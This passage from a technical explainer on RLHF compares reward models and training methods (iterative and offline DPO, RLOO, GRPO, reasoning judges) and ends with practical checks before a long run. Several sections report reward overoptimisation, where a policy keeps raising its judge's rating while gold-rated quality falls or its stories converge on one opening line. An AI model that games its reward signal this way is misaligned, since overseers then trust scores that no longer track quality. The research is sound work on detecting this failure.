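Iterative DPO is hurt more because it turns the reward model's scores into hard labels. In each round, it treats the highest-scoring of eight responses as definitely better than the lowest-scoring. If the reward model has learned a wrong pattern, this selects the responses that show the pattern most clearly, and the next round starts from a policy that already follows it. Random errors would have left the policy near 50%, so the collapse suggests a consistent error. Soft labels limit the damage because when the reward model is uncertain, it gives probabilities near 50%, which barely move the policy.

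Few teams will have labels this bad. Before any flipping, the simulated annotators contradict the gold evaluator's ranking about 30% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels raises this to about 42%, and flipping 45% raises it to about 48%, which is close to chance. Anthropic's reward models matched crowdworkers' choices on 67% to 74% of test pairs, so the column without flipped labels is closest to ordinary human data. The training set also covered only 4,700 prompts. Random errors would do less harm in a larger one, but a bias shared by the annotators would not average out in the same way.

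### Whether offline losses restrain the policy badly

A rival account blames the KL penalty. Online training measures the penalty on what the policy writes now, while offline losses only imitate it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show where the imitation fails. For small $\Delta$, the DPO loss is approximately

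$$0.693 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The middle term favours raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the last term penalises large changes. Reducing the last term moves the policy in the same direction as reducing the KL divergence if the current policy generated the pairs. With pairs from the starting policy, this is true only while the current policy is still close to the starting policy.

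In the three-response example, the DPO loss, including its last term, was the same whether the policy left the probability of the advice to call in sick at 20% or raised it to 95%. But the KL divergence is 0.15 in the first case and 1.35 in the second.

Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with four possible actions, where the action with the highest reward starts with a probability of 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises that probability only to 18%, and the imitated penalty pushes in nearly the same direction as the true one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy chooses that action almost every time. At values of $\beta$ this small, the imitated penalty can even push in the wrong direction.

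To fix this, they weight the pairs in the DPO loss as Ackermann and colleagues did for reward models, and cap the weights. They report less overoptimisation, especially with a small $\beta$, for almost no extra compute. But the proof assumes that the old data can cover everything the current policy writes, and reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the pairs.

Swamy and colleagues argue that poor restraint can't explain the whole gain, partly because online training still did better when they used the same penalty online and offline. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the same formula restrains the policy properly on fresh samples and poorly on old ones, which weakens that point. Two other results are more convincing. Tang and colleagues found that online policies outperformed offline ones at equal KL divergence, so the offline policies didn't lose merely by moving too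 far. And HyPO, which adds a true KL penalty to DPO, improved on DPO but still did worse than PPO.

### How much each explanation can claim

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes it possible to roughly divide the gain between fresh samples and the reward model. They repeated iterative DPO but used the policy's implicit reward to choose the best and worst responses, so the policy learned from fresh samples without a separate reward model. They also combined fresh samples with soft labels from the explicit reward model.

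| Responses | No explicit reward model | Explicit, firm verdicts | Explicit, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 63.3% | – | 68.0% |
| Fresh samples, three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% | 74.3% |

The gap between offline and iterative DPO is 9.4 points. Adding fresh samples first gains 3.5 points, and then adding the explicit reward model gains the other 5.9. Adding the reward model first, through soft labels, gains 4.7 points, and then switching to fresh samples and hard labels gains the other 4.7. The reward model therefore accounts for between half and five-eighths of the gain, depending on the order, and fresh samples account for the rest. The two also work better together. With soft labels throughout, fresh samples add 6.3 points, nearly twice the 3.5 they add without an explicit reward model.

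In this experiment, better restraint comes mostly from using fresh samples, so it doesn't get a separate share of the gain. It can explain at most about half of the gain, and probably less. The idea that scoring is easier to learn than writing is one explanation of why the explicit reward model helps, so it doesn't get a separate share either.

These shares come from one dialogue dataset, a small policy and a simulated annotator, and other experiments suggest that fresh samples can matter more. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the same reward model throughout and gained 30 points on AlpacaEval by refreshing the responses during training, although some of that gain may come from style. In the shuffled-data experiment, the preference model's labels did little to improve small policies when the data was out of order. A DeepMind result suggests that the reward model also matters, since learning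 from fresh labels without one worked much less well than DeepMind's online method with one.

A team that has only its own labels can therefore reasonably try soft labels before spending compute on generation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft labels produced half the gain with 36% of the extra training time, and the worked budget suggests a larger saving when responses are long. If the policy still falls short, fresh samples should improve it further. A reward model trained on more or better labels than the team's own differs because it gives the policy information that the team's pairs lack.

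## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A team looking for a better reward model will usually start with a leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the response already known to be better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores about 25%. Skywork's 8B V2 model leads its table with 84.1.

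Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more damage than others. In the example from *Chasing the Tail*, reversing the ranking of the worse half of the responses did no harm, while reversing the better half lowered the win rate by 30 points. Both reward models are 75% accurate, because each misranks only the pairs that fall entirely within its reversed half, which are a quarter of all random pairs.

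Benchmarks also use responses from other models (20 of them in RewardBench 2), whereas during training the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks everything correctly can still train a policy very slowly if its scores are too close together.

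### Correct order, tiny gaps

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of three responses. Training adjusts their logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The push on the logit of response $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. The table compares two reward models.

| | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
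|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Push on the logit | +0.003 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Scores from model B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Push on the logit | +0.21 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B ranks the two worst responses in the wrong order, but it pushes the policy toward the best response 63 times as strongly. Its mistake has little effect here, because the middle and worst responses both lose probability to the best one.

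Small reward gaps also limit how much training can improve the policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective produces the best response 34% of the time with model A and 77% with model B.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of the first point. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy writes to a prompt. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

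$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

This holds for true reward as well as for the reward model's score. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. When variance is low, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that would let it grow quickly.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher score than all the others. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. It shows that such reward models exist, but not how common they are. The theorem also doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the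 scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Seven scorers for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold evaluator. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the gold evaluator's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

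They rescaled all the scores to the same overall spread, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of that spread that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy learn which response to a prompt is better.

| Scorer | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
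|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% from the policy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% from the policy | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold evaluator, shrunken scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Gold evaluator | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

They trained the policy against each scorer with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others drawn for the same prompt. The perfect scorer with shrunken scores raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than the gold evaluator. With more training, true reward under the trained models levelled off sooner than under the gold evaluator and could fall, so accuracy matters more in long runs. More accurate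 scorers also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

In this experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. In three variations with a 1B policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in all four experiments, at 0.29 to 0.94. The experiments compared few scorers, and including the artificial one makes accuracy look worse than it would among ordinary reward models. The results support checking both properties, but not replacing accuracy with variance.

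Of the five reward models in the first five rows, the one trained on no pairs from the policy is the most accurate on UltraFeedback responses but the least accurate at ranking what the policy writes. A team that tested the five on UltraFeedback responses would therefore choose it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

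The best reward model also depended on the policy. The experiments used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, to train several small policies. The model that scored 74.5 was best for a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, ahead of both models that scored around 90. For the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama, the 90.9 model was best. The 65.4 model's rewards had the highest variance, and policies trained with it gained the most on its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy.

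### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes most of the difference between models A and B. Model A then pushes the best response's logit by 0.41 and model B by 0.47, a 15% difference instead of a 63-fold one. GRPO would also almost completely undo the shrinking in the artificial scorer. With only two samples per prompt, the division removes all information about the size of the gap between their scores, leaving one response at +1 and the other at −1.

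Razin and colleagues repeated their experiment on public reward models with GRPO instead of RLOO. The reward model with the lowest variance ranked first for two of the three policies and second for the third. With RLOO it had ranked first for one policy and second for the other two, so this is only weak evidence that GRPO's normalisation helped.

However, normalisation can't make a small gap more reliable. Suppose model A's scores also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Model A would then rank the best response above the middle one only 56% of the time, but GRPO would train on each of these rankings as strongly as on a clear one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes dividing by the scores' standard deviation as an adaptive step size, so the steps are longest where the scores differ least. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate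 is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Drawing more samples per prompt lowers this minimum.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards raised win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with a learned Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with noise-free rewards. A team using GRPO should therefore care more about the size of score gaps relative to the reward model's errors than about their absolute size.

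### Judges that reason before they answer

Score gaps can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy can also be a poor predictor of policy quality when the policy learns only which response won. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with judges and online DPO in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

Their task was creative writing. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model as the gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 more pairs and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the new labels. They used supervised fine-tuning for judges that give only an answer and GRPO for judges that write out their reasoning first.

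Each judge then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the system discarded pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out. The gold evaluator rated the policies every ten steps over about 460 training steps.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on the fixed pairs at every size. But the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings.

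| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. The policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In a separate comparison with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the judge's rating of the policy kept rising. The policy overoptimised against the judge even though the judge was trained on the gold evaluator's labels.

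The same pattern appeared within the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy. They suggest that because GRPO rewards only the final answer, a judge may learn reasoning that gives the right verdicts on human stories but fails on the policy's stories. They didn't test this explanation.

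### How far to trust the reversal

The two kinds of judge differ both in how they were trained and in whether they reason, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. Each setting has only one training run, and the intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons. The gold evaluator also chose the peaks that it then rated.

A more serious problem is that the gold evaluator is an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it and the answer-only judges may share preferences unrelated to good writing. Raychev and colleagues checked with a different evaluator, a 235B Qwen3 model, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, a result the researchers call inconclusive.

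The result looks worse than inconclusive because the gold evaluator's leads of 135 and 269 points in those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80. Although the second evaluator used different criteria and saw each pair in only one order, any real advantage of answer-only judges is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

A policy can also earn high ratings for stories with little variety. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line when ratings peaked.

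The experiment still gives a team little reason to use a reasoning judge. Even if the two kinds of judge train equally good policies, the answer-only judge is much faster. A team that wants reasoning judges for another purpose should at least compare earlier checkpoints, since the most accurate checkpoint may not be the best for training.

### Judges larger than the policy

With a 4B policy, larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was more than three times the policy's size. The table gives the average gold rating of each run's five best checkpoints. The compute column gives estimated FLOPs per prompt, in units of $10^{12}$, assuming 500-token prompts and responses as in the worked budget.

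| Policy | Answer-only judge | Gold Elo | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 100 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 124 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 160 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 176 |

In the table, an 8B policy with a 4B judge reached a rating of 1645, while a 4B policy with an 8B judge reached 1513. But Raychev and colleagues didn't match compute, and the first combination uses about 40% more. It is fairer to compare it with a 4B policy and a 14B judge, which use about as much compute (the same amount if the stories are long). That combination's rating is only 15 points lower, and the 4B policy takes half as much compute to run after training. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better than the 8B policy with the 4B judge, by 1488 to 1402.

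The ratings also include any advantage the 8B model had before training. The first three rows are more relevant to a team that has already chosen its starting policy. Moving from a 4B to a 14B judge raised the rating by 163 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 72%, for about 60% more compute. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8B judge was slightly ahead of the 14B one. Raychev and colleagues didn't test whether the 4B judge would have caught up if the policy had used the extra compute to draw more samples.

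### The more pessimistic result from 2024

An earlier experiment found much less benefit from large reward models. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used them to train a 9B GLM4 policy. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before this training.

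| Training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 samples per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 samples | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 53.1 | 53.9 |

PPO with four samples improved results by 1.6 points with the 9B reward model and by 2.8 points with the 32B one. Hou and colleagues describe the gains from the larger reward model as modest. The difference here is small in points, but it increased the benefit of PPO by 75%.

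In the table, PPO with four samples and the 32B reward model scored half a point higher than PPO with 16 samples and the 9B reward model. Under the assumptions of the worked budget, it would also use only about a third as much compute, not counting the compute for training the reward model. The half-point difference could easily be chance, but at these sizes the larger reward model looks like at least as good a use of a fixed budget as four times as many samples.

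On chat, however, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Hou and colleagues measured this on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, after removing its reasoning questions. They suspect that the larger reward model learned the noise in the preference labels. That could explain part of the disagreement with Raychev and colleagues. They trained their judges on labels from a single evaluator, which are much more consistent than human labels, and used the same evaluator in the final test.

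The studies also differ in their range of model sizes and their measure of success. Hou and colleagues compared reward models 3.6 times apart in size, while Raychev and colleagues compared judges up to 23 times apart. A policy can learn to write stories that an evaluator likes without learning any new facts, but a science benchmark has questions that it can't answer however accurately the reward model scores its attempts. Hou and colleagues found that policy training produced much smaller improvements than best-of-n with the same reward models. They normalised the scores within each prompt, so too little spread in the scores is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

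They also report that larger policies gain less from RLHF. With the 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. This needn't conflict with the high rating of Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy, because that rating measured the policy's quality after training, not how much it had improved.

### Which cheap tests predict the result

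The most reliable way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each and have people judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its top-ranked response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with offline DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting policies and a few baselines.

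| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B (first version) | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B (first version) | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

Size alone was a poor guide to which reward model to use. Four of the nine policies were no better than the starting policy, including the one trained with the largest reward model. The two Athene reward models differ almost ninefold in size, but the policies trained with them performed too similarly to rank.

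Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, plain accuracy on pairs that people had voted on best predicted the trained policy's results, with a correlation of 0.77. Using the reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because the policy exploits the reward model wherever it is weak. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. Accuracy can therefore be a useful test, but its usefulness depends heavily on which pairs are chosen.

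With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Some of the same researchers built the Athene models, which came first and second. The policies were trained offline, on responses from the starting policy, so they could not drift towards responses the reward model had not seen. In online training, accuracy on a fixed set of human preference pairs may be a weaker predictor of how good the policy will be.

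Malik and colleagues used new prompts for RewardBench 2 so that it would predict better than its predecessor. They report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results and give a weaker but still useful signal for PPO. They warn that a reward model from a different model family than the policy can make PPO much less effective, whatever its benchmark score. Frick and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, but they used offline DPO. InternLM2 7B improved their Llama policy, while Skywork's Llama-based reward model didn't. Others have also found that accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor predictor of policy performance, including Kim and colleagues in a 2025 paper on reward model evaluation and overoptimisation, which Raychev and colleagues cite.

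### Checks before a long run

A team choosing between two or three reward models can learn more from checks on its own policy than from a leaderboard. These checks cost little compared with the $1,180 online pass or the labels in the worked budget.

1. Measure agreement on current responses. The team samples two responses to each of 400 prompts from the latest policy and has people choose between them. At $1 a label this costs $400, and an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The team should look at the worst category of prompt as well as the average, and repeat the check once training has changed the policy noticeably.
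2. Measure the spread of scores. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts are enough, about 1% of the responses in the online pass. If nearly all the variance lies between prompts, the reward model hardly distinguishes between the policy's responses. A team using GRPO can also reword some responses without changing their meaning and score them again. If the scores change by as much as they usually differ within a group, normalisation will mostly amplify noise.
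3. Draw a best-of-n curve. For a few hundred prompts, the reward model picks the best of 1, 4, 16 and 32 responses, and people or an unrelated judge compare the picks. If quality peaks before 32, a long run against this reward model will probably overoptimise. A curve that keeps rising is less informative, because best-of-32 has a KL divergence of only 2.5 and online training can move the policy much further.
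4. Run a short trial. Training for a tenth of the planned steps costs about $120 per reward model. An evaluator from a different model family should compare the saved checkpoints, and someone should read 20 or 30 responses side by side. A reader would notice at once if nearly all of them began with the same line.
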